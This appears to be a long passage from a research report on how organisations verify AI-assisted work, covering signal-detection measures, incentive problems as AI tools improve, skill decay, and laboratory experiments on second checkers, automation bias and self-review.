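The 4.5 in the earlier calculation therefore assumes that either person can block a conclusion, a rule that nearly doubles false alarms. Requiring both to reject a conclusion almost eliminates false alarms but lets more errors through than a single checker would. Some organisations use arbitration instead and pay a third person to settle disagreements.

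In Bui and Mai's tests, whether a reviewer helped depended on how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones. Two language models reviewed the same 1,000 multiple-choice answers drafted by a third model, 786 of them correct. Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 wrong answers but changed 122 correct ones to wrong, a net loss of 24. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and changed 66 to wrong, a net gain of 27. Each had scored 803 when answering the questions alone, so a test of subject knowledge would not have shown which was the better reviewer.

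Psychologists use a measure called d-prime (d′) to separate a checker's skill from their readiness to reject. They assume that every conclusion arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the checker rejects a conclusion when the suspicion passes a threshold. The suspicion aroused by correct conclusions forms one bell curve, and the suspicion aroused by wrong ones forms another of the same width, further up the scale. D-prime is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. When it is zero, the checker can't tell correct conclusions from wrong ones. A checker who is more ready to reject has a lower threshold, so they catch more errors and reject more correct conclusions, but d′ stays the same.

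The formula is d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the checker in the example, 70 per cent becomes 0.52 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64, so d′ is about 2.17.

By this measure, part of the second checker's apparent contribution is only a greater readiness to flag cases. If the first checker lowered their threshold until they raised as many false alarms as the pair, they would catch about 81 per cent of errors and miss 9.6. That would achieve about half of the pair's reduction in missed errors, from 15 to 4.5, without a second person or any added skill.

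A second checker adds evidence if the two checkers see different things. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use the standard rule that the squares of d′ add up when the sources are independent. Two checkers at 2.17 therefore have a combined d′ of about 3.07. To get the full benefit, they have to combine how suspicious each of them is, because a yes or no discards information. They could then let just under four errors through while rejecting no more correct conclusions than one checker does. This is a reason to have each checker record how doubtful a conclusion looks as well as whether it passes.

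The rule overstates the evidence when the sources overlap. The economist Alex Moehring found that radiologists didn't account for how often they and an AI tool were looking at the same information, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. A certifier who treats agreement with the tool as a second opinion makes the same mistake. The calculation also requires the two bell curves to have the same width, which a firm can test on its own staff.

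### Why a better tool makes vigilance harder to pay for

The miss rates so far have been constant, but people choose how carefully to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that motivating people to check carefully becomes more expensive as the tool improves, because careful checking rarely finds anything. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose checking a conclusion carefully costs the checker £10 worth of effort, and the firm pays a bonus for every conclusion that turns out to be right. Checking raises the share of correct conclusions from 95 to 98.5 per cent. The bonus must be about £286 for a 3.5-point better chance of earning it to be worth £10 to the checker. Over 1,000 conclusions, the firm pays the bonus 985 times, spending about £281,000 to obtain £10,000 worth of effort. If a better tool makes only five errors in 1,000 and checking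 catches the same share of them, checking adds only 0.35 percentage points. The bonus then rises to about £2,857 and the total to £2.85 million.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by accepting the tool's occasional failures or even preferring a less reliable tool. A tool that fails in predictable places is cheaper because the checker can concentrate on those places.

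*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of the result. When pay is proportional to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as the inverse of the tool's error rate. More elaborate bonuses may slow this growth but can't stop it, as long as pay depends only on whether the work was right.

The proof assumes that the firm can't observe effort, that checkers care only about money and effort, and that pay never falls below zero. Conscientious staff or penalties would weaken the conclusion. Suppose the firm charged the checker £286 for each wrong conclusion approved under the weaker tool. A careful checker would let 15 through and lose about £4,300. Under the better tool the charge would have to be £2,857, but only 1.5 errors would get through, so the expected loss would be the same. Professionals who can lose their licence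 over a bad signature face a similar penalty, which is an argument for naming a single certifier. Penalties have a limit, though, because they must grow as the tool improves and can't exceed what the checker has to lose.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If the firm plants errors in 50 of the 1,000 conclusions and pays £286 for each catch, a careful checker finds 35 and earns about £10,000, however accurate the tool is. The scheme fails if checkers can recognise the planted errors without doing the work, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the tool made in the past. The firm must also know the right answers and correct the planted errors before anyone relies on the work. Yin and colleagues tried the method on survey and protein data but assumed how checkers would respond to pay, so they have not shown that it works on real staff.

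### How much to check

As an AI tool improves, a worker's effort may disappear suddenly instead of fading. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who can do a task manually, give it to an AI tool and check the result, or give it to the tool and not check. Suppose an auditor working manually gets 95 per cent of conclusions right and a tool gets 85 per cent right. The auditor keeps doing the work. When the tool reaches 90 per cent, the effort saved may outweigh the auditor's own loss from the extra errors, so the auditor gives it all the work and checks nothing. The tool's improvement then lowers the firm's accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent.

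The switch is abrupt because gains and losses in the model rise in proportion to the share of work handed over, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Quality falls only if errors hurt the worker less, relative to effort, than they hurt the employer. If their interests coincided, access to the tool could not make the employer worse off.

Lijo considers a checker who does take into account the full consequences of an escaped error, knows the tool's error rate and follows the search law. In one illustration, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only when the tool errs in more than about 0.85 per cent of cases. For the 1,000 conclusions with 50 errors, the optimal checking time under the model is about nine minutes per conclusion, which leaves 8.5 errors. If the tool improves and makes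 only 20 errors, the optimal time falls to about four minutes and the same 8.5 errors remain. A better tool therefore saves time without improving the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85 per cent.

That exact result holds only if detection follows the search law. Another of Lijo's conclusions depends less on that assumption. A checker who overestimates the tool's accuracy will never check more, or let through fewer errors, than one who knows its true error rate. A checker who believed that this tool made five errors per 1,000, when it made 50, would not check at all and would let all 50 through.

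Lijo also tested checking effort with an AI model as the reviewer, so the results may not apply to people. Each draft gave nine financial figures for three companies, and the reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. It caught 32 per cent of planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught almost four times as many errors as each later one did on average, partly because the reviewer was good at choosing where to look. Yet when it could decide how many figures to check, it checked all or none in 96 per cent of reviews. When it was told that 3 per cent of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30 per cent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5 per cent of the 40 drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

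A tool that reports its own confidence can help a checker decide where to look. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI models on document work of the kind financial firms do. Without stated confidence, a reviewer who wanted to keep errors to 1 per cent had to inspect everything. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer had to inspect only 49 per cent, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. A firm could use the time saved to have a second checker inspect the doubtful half, without adding to the total checking time.

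The saving depends on a model's stated confidence helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. When Ahuja's models summarised real company filings, it barely did. The calculation also involved no human reviewers, so it leaves out errors they would miss. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) nevertheless give similar advice in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, based on evidence about people. They found that people make less effort when the AI is confident, and concluded that the best policy was to automate confident cases and send uncertain ones to a person.

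### Keeping up the skill and measuring it

People who seldom check without a tool may lose the ability to do so. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which skill fades without practice and practice costs money. As the automated checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while it is working, so the organisation rationally pays for less practice. In their simulation, people using the best automated checker catch 99.3 per cent of errors, compared with 86.8 per cent for those using the weakest. When the automated checker fails after long use, people used to the best one catch 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for those used to the weakest.

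Retraining after a failure comes too late for the first decisions. If staff lose a tenth of their skill each month and new training takes four months to work, the organisation must start with 37 per cent more skill than the job requires.

Gan and Gan's conclusion could reverse if the tool made expert judgement more valuable instead of replacing it, or if cheap training preserved the skill. They cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The decline fits the model, but it could reflect changes in effort or in the patients rather than lost skill.

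Nuclear regulators already require practice. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest a similar rule for checkers, requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking based on how many errors the organisation needs them to catch.

To measure a checker's skill, an organisation can plant errors among cases it has already verified and record both misses and false alarms. Small tests are imprecise. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so a checker who scores 2.17 could easily have a true value of 1.9 or 2.4. Testing the person alone, the tool alone and then both together can also reveal automation bias. If the square of the combined d′ is less than the sum of the squares of the two separate values, either the person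 and the tool share evidence or the person defers to the tool too readily.

A firm can use the same cases to estimate the correlation between two checkers, provided they don't confer. If each misses 30 of 100 planted errors, about nine will get past both if the checkers are independent, and 19 or 20 if their correlation is 0.5. However, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

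## Laboratory experiments on adding a second checker

How much a second checker adds depends partly on how hard both people work, which experiments can measure. An early American experiment used a flight simulator, and a group at the Technical University of Berlin has since used a simulated chemical plant, imitation X-ray images and pictures of circuit boards. Two people who checked one after the other generally did better than one person, but two people who watched an automated system at the same time often did not.

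### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt published the experiment in a journal in 2000. The 144 students who took part worked as 48 two-person crews and 48 solo operators. On each of four simulated flights, they tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone.

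An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response. Over the four flights it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right, so checking the instruments would have exposed every error. Both students in each crew were responsible for watching the instruments. The pilot also handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

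On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). Crews did not do significantly better than solo operators on either measure. If two people had each missed 1.85 events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, but it could easily have failed to detect a smaller one, such as half an event per crew.

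Skitka also varied the training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others that they had to. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students told they could check and 3.31 for those told they had to. Adding the word "Verify" to the on-screen instructions had no effect on either kind of error. None of the training reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that students warned about errors can check an instruction they receive, but nothing alerts them to an event they have overlooked.

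The missed events were not hard to see. In a separate experiment in the same report, students who flew without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100. But adding a co-pilot who followed the same aid as the pilot did not restore the alertness of someone flying without it.

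The crews may have performed poorly because each student relied on the other, because both relied on the aid, or because the multiplication kept the co-pilot too busy to help. Skitka could not tell which explanation was right because the experiment recorded responses but not how often anyone looked at the instruments. A companion study found that crews of trained pilots also made both kinds of error, but it had no comparable group of solo pilots.

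### Sharing the watch over a chemical plant

The Berlin researchers Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To cross-check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings, starting within five seconds, before the display moved on.

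Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same automated system and that the researchers would judge only the pair's combined performance on that task. Participants working alone fully cross-checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with about 85 for those who believed they had a partner. The gap grew during the session because participants working alone gradually checked slightly more and the others slightly less.

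The researchers then counted a diagnosis as checked if at least one member of a pair had checked it. Pairs covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than the 112 covered by people working alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey concluded that social loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. Their figures are also consistent with a smaller loss. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone and chosen their cases independently, a pair would have covered about 137 diagnoses. On that calculation, loafing removed about half of the possible gain, and the sample was too small to distinguish the remaining gain from chance. The automated system never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

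Earlier studies with similar simulators had also found that people checked less when they shared the task. According to Cymek and colleagues, one of these studies (Domeinski and colleagues, 2007) reported a higher risk of omission errors among participants who shared the task as well. But these studies could not show whether a pair did better than one person, because people working alone already checked almost everything.

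*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) describes an experiment with 46 people that tested whether expecting individual feedback makes people who share supervision check more. People in one group worked alone, and those in the other two shared the supervision. One of the sharing groups knew that the researchers would track each person's checks and report the results to them afterwards. People who shared the task without expecting feedback checked less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. Expecting feedback reduced this effect.

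Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, compared the same three arrangements in two experiments and also measured how well pairs did. People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' catches combined, these pairs did no better than one person. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed one person.

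The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it could not have taught participants to check better. Expecting someone to look at their individual records was enough to improve their checking. An audit firm could create the same expectation by planting known errors in an AI tool's output and later telling each reviewer how many they had caught. Having two reviewers sign a form would not have this effect if the firm only ever learned whether the pair had missed an error.

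### One checker after another

A certifier normally starts after the operator has finished. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied people who checked a document for errors at different positions in a sequence of checkers. The second checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had checked it first, but not when the first checker was less reliable. They also found that a second check could strengthen or obscure people's sense of accountability, depending on how it was arranged, and that accountability improved both accuracy and time spent.

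Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared blinded and open checks in a simulated chemical factory. Participants did three tasks at once, one of which was checking the quality of chemical products. Some did this check alone, and others did it as the first or second member of a pair. Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*.

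In the blinded experiment, neither checker put in less effort than people working alone. In the open experiment, the second checker received a partner's ratings, which were almost always right. An alert warned that a product was deficient but did not identify the fault, so the second checker had to go through all the measurements again to confirm it. Second checkers reduced their effort considerably and did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. They also found fewer of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

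First checkers in the open experiment worked as hard as people working alone. They knew that a partner would see their verdicts, whereas nobody was going to check the second checker's work. In both experiments, pairs still checked more products in total and found more defects than one person, so the second checker was worth adding even when that person slackened.

### Searching images without other work to do

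Cymek's 2024 study tested whether the same pattern would appear when people had only one task. Participants looked for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, in 320 blurred images that resembled mammograms, and had to ignore the letter F. One image in ten contained an E. Moving the mouse over an image sharpened a small part of it at a time, which let the computer record how much participants inspected and for how long. A coloured frame around the images warned people who were taking too long but did not stop them.

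The blinded experiment had 60 participants and the open one 57. Second inspectors in the open experiment believed the marks they saw came from a partner, but Cymek had scripted them. The script marked every E in the first three-quarters of the session and none of the nine in the last quarter, as if a good colleague had become tired.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
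|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: letters found out of 9, average per quarter | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Open: letters found out of 9, last quarter | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Open: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Open: false alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

In the blinded experiment, one person found 40 per cent of the letters and a pair found 71 per cent. Given the two inspectors' individual scores, a pair with independent misses would have found about 73 per cent, so their misses were nearly uncorrelated. The pair also raised 3.00 false alarms over the session, against 1.60 for one person, nearly double, as expected when either person can flag a case.

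In the open experiment, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors searched for longer than people working alone, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Second inspectors found about as many of the nine unmarked letters as people working alone did. They also raised very few false alarms, which suggests that they added a mark only when they were confident.

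Cymek found no clear advantage for either method. In the last quarter, pairs found about 70 per cent of the letters in the blinded experiment and 67 per cent in the open one. This is weak evidence about a real open check because nobody in the experiment reviewed a real partner's work. Cymek formed the open pairs afterwards by combining first inspectors with second inspectors who had seen the scripted marks. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the letters, and a second inspector who saw such incomplete work might have searched harder. The script also contained no false marks, so the experiment did not test whether second inspectors would accept a colleague's wrong verdict. The equivalent error in the lease example would be a certifier approving a wrong lease term.

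Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image as people working alone. The experiment therefore shows that a second search found more than a single search at the pace the coloured frame encouraged, but not whether one person with twice the time would have done as well.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for keeping checkers apart. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Checking a date in an AI summary against the contract is a matching task, whereas deciding whether a warehousing agreement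 amounts to a lease requires analysis. The experiment compared two kinds of pair, so it does not show how much either improved on one person.

### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first checker with a machine. They analysed data from 42 students who spent about 90 minutes searching 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The images contained 96 defects.

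Some students worked alone. Others received images that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had scripted these marks too, marking every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but leaving five unmarked in the last quarter.

Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.23, so the first group missed more than twice as many. Yet both groups uncovered similar proportions of each image, spent similar amounts of time on it, and reported trying hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

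The result rests on five defects and a small sample, but it is relevant to any organisation that monitors its reviewers. Even if a firm's logs showed that a certifier had opened all 200 contracts and spent several minutes on each, the firm would not know whether the certifier had read them attentively. Planting errors in the contracts would be a better test of attention.

The robot was still useful. Students working alone missed about a fifth of the 96 defects, or roughly 19. A student who left the robot's correct marks in place and found 3.30 of the five defects it had not marked would have missed fewer than two. A reliable first check can greatly improve the finished work even if it makes a person worse at finding the remaining errors.

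### Why the results differ

Whether people think their own effort is needed may matter more than timing, which also differed between the experiments. In the chemical plant simulator, one diligent person could cross-check almost every diagnosis, so a partner's checks could easily seem unnecessary, whereas in the search for letters, one person found fewer than half. Participants in the blinded letter search expected the researchers to judge only their combined performance, as in the plant experiments, but they still did not reduce their effort.

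A second checker who sees the first checker's verdicts can also judge how good the first checker is. Conte and Jacobs found that second checkers put in less effort only when the first checker was reliable. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, had people look for flaws in materials using ultrasonic images. Some second inspectors were told that their predecessor was highly experienced, which Bertović expected to make them relax. But the predecessor had found only about two-thirds of the flaws, and these inspectors did at least as well as those who were told nothing about the predecessor's experience. They were apparently influenced more by the work they saw than by the predecessor's reputation.

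Workload may explain why second checkers reduced their effort so much more in the 2022 factory experiment than in the 2024 letter search. The factory participants had two other tasks, and people under pressure may be more willing to leave a shared task to a partner. Cymek offers this only as a possibility, because the experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, the marks in the letter search showed exactly where to look, but the factory alerts did not.

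If these explanations are right, an open check is weakest when the first verdict is usually correct and the second checker is busy. A manager reviewing a good AI tool's output at the end of a busy week meets both conditions. Blinding hides the first verdict from the manager, and individual feedback gives the manager a reason to keep looking for errors.

In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. They concluded that none showed two people to be better than one at detecting errors. The review predates Cymek's letter searches, in which pairs clearly did better. Its conclusion is also hard to reconcile with *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, in which pairs did better when they expected individual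 feedback. The review does show that little evidence supported a practice safety-critical industries had used for decades.

### Students, short sessions and current AI tools

Most participants were students or other recruits with no experience of the task, and none worked for more than about 90 minutes. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports the circuit-board researchers' view that motivation falls much further during long, routine shifts with little monitoring. People in a laboratory also know they are being studied, which probably discourages loafing. But an auditor who could lose a licence has a stronger reason to be careful than a student earning €20. The effect in a real office could therefore be larger or smaller.

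The partners in the Berlin experiments were strangers with equal expertise, and many were imaginary. The experiments therefore could not show whether a junior auditor would contradict a senior colleague.

The tasks also favour the second checker in one respect. Everyone can recognise a letter E, so participants missed it through inattention, and two people's lapses of attention seldom coincide. Two professionals checking an AI-written document can also miss the same error because neither knows enough to spot it, so the nearly uncorrelated misses in the letter search are a poor guide to how often both would overlook an error.

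Experiments that randomly add a second human checker to the output of a current language model are hard to find. The closest recent research looks at how responsible people feel when they work with AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people whose team had committed a moral failure rated their own responsibility at 47.8 on average if their teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a person. This suggests that an AI partner need not make people feel less responsible. But the circuit-board students felt responsible for their work and still missed more defects after the robot's check.

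Software design may also matter. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied discussions between two people and an AI agent under several screen layouts. One discussant reported less social loafing with a round-table layout than with layouts that put the agent at the periphery or in a separate breakout space. The other reported no significant difference. These results are self-reports about a discussion, and participants did not have to find errors in the agent's output.

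## Experiments on people checking their own AI-assisted work

An organisation deciding whether to appoint a separate certifier needs to know whether operators miss errors that an outsider would catch. Researchers could test this directly by having auditors prompt an AI tool for lists of leases, then randomly assigning each list to be checked by either the auditor who prompted it or a colleague. The main gap in the evidence on splitting the two roles is that no published experiment seems to have done this with AI output, though one may exist in a specialist field.

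Existing experiments study either operators, who prompt the AI themselves, or outsiders, who check output they did not prompt, but not both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants questioned ChatGPT themselves and then decided what to believe. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants looked for errors that researchers had planted in prepared answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier experiments by task, how the AI's errors arose and what participants did about them, but has no column for who wrote the prompt.

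Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) noted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that little research covers how people check such output in everyday use. They surveyed 1,503 US adults, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. The survey could not measure how many errors respondents found.

Operators correct the mistakes they notice as they work, so any errors left in a finished list are ones they have already missed. To be fair, the missing experiment would have to give the operator the same extra checking time as the colleague, and plant some errors after the prompting was over, so that neither person had seen them before.

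### Arguments disguised as someone else's

The nearest experimental evidence comes from logic problems. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people to solve five short problems online and explain each answer. They then showed participants the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different answer, supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the reminder gave an answer the participant had not chosen, and the argument attributed to someone else was the participant's own. About half of the participants noticed the switch. Of the 108 who did not, 56 per cent rejected their own argument.

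A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their mind while writing. The researchers could therefore compare how critical people were while writing an argument and when they later took it for a stranger's. These figures are for participants who missed the switch:

| | Rejected when wrong | Rejected when right |
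|---|---|---|
| Own quick answer, while writing the argument (second experiment) | 20% | 24% |
| Own argument, taken for a stranger's (first experiment) | 66% | 41% |
| Own argument, taken for a stranger's (second experiment) | 69% | 43% |

People who thought their own argument was a stranger's were more willing to reject it and better at telling correct arguments from incorrect ones, with a d′ of about 0.65 compared with roughly zero while writing. But they also rejected more than two-fifths of their own correct arguments, so a certifier who behaved like this would send back a lot of sound work.

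The set-up probably exaggerates the benefit of distance. The researchers attributed the correct answer to people who had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer to people who had been right. Anyone judging their own bad argument therefore had the right answer in front of them, which a certifier does not. In the second experiment, the share of correct answers rose from 43 to 64 per cent, but it would have reached 57 per cent if everyone had kept the answer attributed to them.

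Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also objects that the analysis left out everyone who noticed the switch. Those participants had tended to do better on the problems, so the rest may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

Participants may have been critical because they believed they had reached a different conclusion from the one they were reading about. Trouche and colleagues argue that people examine arguments closely when they disagree with the conclusion, whoever wrote them. If so, a certifier who expects the lease list to be right will be as lenient as the operator, while one who has already read the warehousing agreement and decided that it is a lease will look hard at a list that omits it.

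A follow-up, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), used estimates instead of arguments. In the first of four experiments, 99 people guessed the life expectancy in eight countries. For one country, the researchers told participants that an arbitrary figure was their own guess and presented their real guess as another person's advice. Those who missed the switch leaned towards the figure they thought was theirs, and the other three experiments had the same result. People seem to favour a figure simply because they believe it is their own.

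This favouritism would affect certifiers as well as operators. If a certifier draws up a separate list that differs from the operator's, each person will probably favour their own, which is a reason to have a third person arbitrate.

Proofreading may be difficult for a different reason, because writers know what they meant and may read the intended sentence instead of the one on the page. Similarly, an auditor who asked for "all lease agreements" but meant all leases may read the tool's list as a list of all leases. A colleague who sees the prompt for the first time is more likely to notice that its wording is narrower.

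### Whether AI output feels like one's own

Trouche and colleagues studied answers people had worked out themselves, but an operator may write only a line of instructions. Whether the self-review threat applies to AI output depends partly on whether operators feel the output is theirs.

People's sense of ownership seems to grow with the work they put in. For *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) ran two experiments in which people wrote short stories themselves or prompted an AI tool to write them. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more strongly that the story was theirs. For *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own work and one that did not. People felt that the work was theirs when they had led, revised or rewritten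 it, but not when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. Some felt strong ownership of work they could not have done without AI.

An auditor who has spent a morning rewording prompts is therefore more likely to be attached to the list than one who accepted the first result. But the second auditor may feel less responsible for the list, and so check it less carefully. According to a research review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), users of language models report feeling less responsible for the ideas they generate. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less connected to their AI-assisted creative work than to their unaided work and rated it as less creative, so they don't seem to overrate whatever the tool gives them.

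Operators could judge the output too leniently if they feel attached to it, or check it carelessly if they feel detached from it. These studies measured feelings rather than missed errors, so they can't show which risk is greater.

Using a tool may also change what the operator recognises as an error. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes an experiment in which people worked with a systematically biased classifier and later repeated its mistakes when working without it. An auditor who spends a year with a tool that never lists warehousing agreements as leases may stop thinking of them as leases. A certifier from outside the team would help only if they had not also spent that year using the tool.

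### Errors that creators filmed

A newsroom study was more realistic but far less controlled. Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned web articles into short acted videos, or reels. A tool based on the language model GPT-4 suggested characters and drafted scripts. The students chose among the drafts, said they rewrote about half of the text, and performed the scripts on camera. An editor, who was one of the researchers, then decided whether each reel was fit to publish.

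The students made 26 reels, 20 of them with the tool. The editor found 15 major errors, which required refilming the whole reel, and traced 11 of them to the tool. She also found 19 minor errors, which required refilming only part of the reel, and traced 15 of them to the tool.

The students had to speak the lines in the scripts, so they had not just skimmed them. Still, the students included phrases such as "a little bird told me", which is a poor way for a journalist to attribute information. When asked why, they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted flawed suggestions.

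Few of the errors were factual. The most common major fault was a tone so positive that the news sounded like advertising, and others included excessive length and too few facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the tool because making such videos was new to them. If so, the editor caught the faults because she had firmer standards, and an equally inexperienced student might have approved the same reels. In audit, too, a manager who reviews a junior's work is usually more experienced as well as less involved, so it is unclear which difference explains the errors the manager catches.

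The count of 11 out of 15 also needs careful reading, because the editor blamed the tool for any error in a script it had drafted, even if a student had edited the script and should have caught the error. Most reels used the tool, so it had more opportunities to introduce errors than the students working alone. Every error the editor found was one the student had left in. The study had no group in which students rechecked their own reels after a few days, so nobody knows how many they would have caught themselves.

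The editor's criticism may also have taught the students to check better. Every student had to refilm their first reel completely. One student's fifth and sixth reels needed no changes, but another student still had to refilm the fifth. A firm could start by having outsiders review all of a new operator's work, then reduce each operator's review as their work improved, though this would leave the firm exposed if an operator later became less careful.

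### What only the operator knows

In three cases, the students caught serious failures before the editor had to. In one, a story about childbirth support, the tool suggested that the creators play pregnant Black women from the article. They felt they could not do this respectfully, so they rewrote the roles as worried relatives. In another, a story about domestic violence, the student who had originally reported it saw that the tool's playful script was wrong and wrote her own. That reel received by far the most views. These students knew who would perform the script or what the people in the story had been through, which was information the tool didn't have.

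The operator of a lease tool can have the same kind of knowledge. An auditor who visited the client's warehouse may find it odd that the list has no lease for it. The auditor who ran the tool also remembers the discarded drafts and any files that failed to load.

The editor noticed that the newsroom students also eventually learned to predict, up to a point, what the tool would suggest. A certifier who sees only finished output may take much longer to learn where a tool tends to go wrong.

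The operator's advantage depends partly on memory, which is unreliable. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people developed ideas with and without AI and later tried to recall where each part had come from. When they had used AI for only the idea, their odds of correctly identifying who had elaborated it were 65 per cent lower than when they had done everything themselves. The odds were 63 per cent lower when they had used AI for only the elaboration. They fell less when people had used AI for both steps, so it may be hardest to remember who did what in work that mixes human and AI contributions. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

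An auditor who wrote some entries and accepted others from the tool may therefore be confident but wrong when telling the certifier which are which. An automatic log of the prompts, sources and discarded drafts would be more reliable than the auditor's memory.

### Accountability as an alternative

If operators check badly because they don't care enough, a firm could try making them more accountable before paying for a second person. The Berlin experiments with simulated plants supported this for people who share a task, because participants who expected individual feedback kept checking. The evidence is less clear for people who work alone with automation.

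Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they performed and how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation, found only in a later analysis of the data. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case a firm couldn't improve checking just by trying to make people feel accountable.

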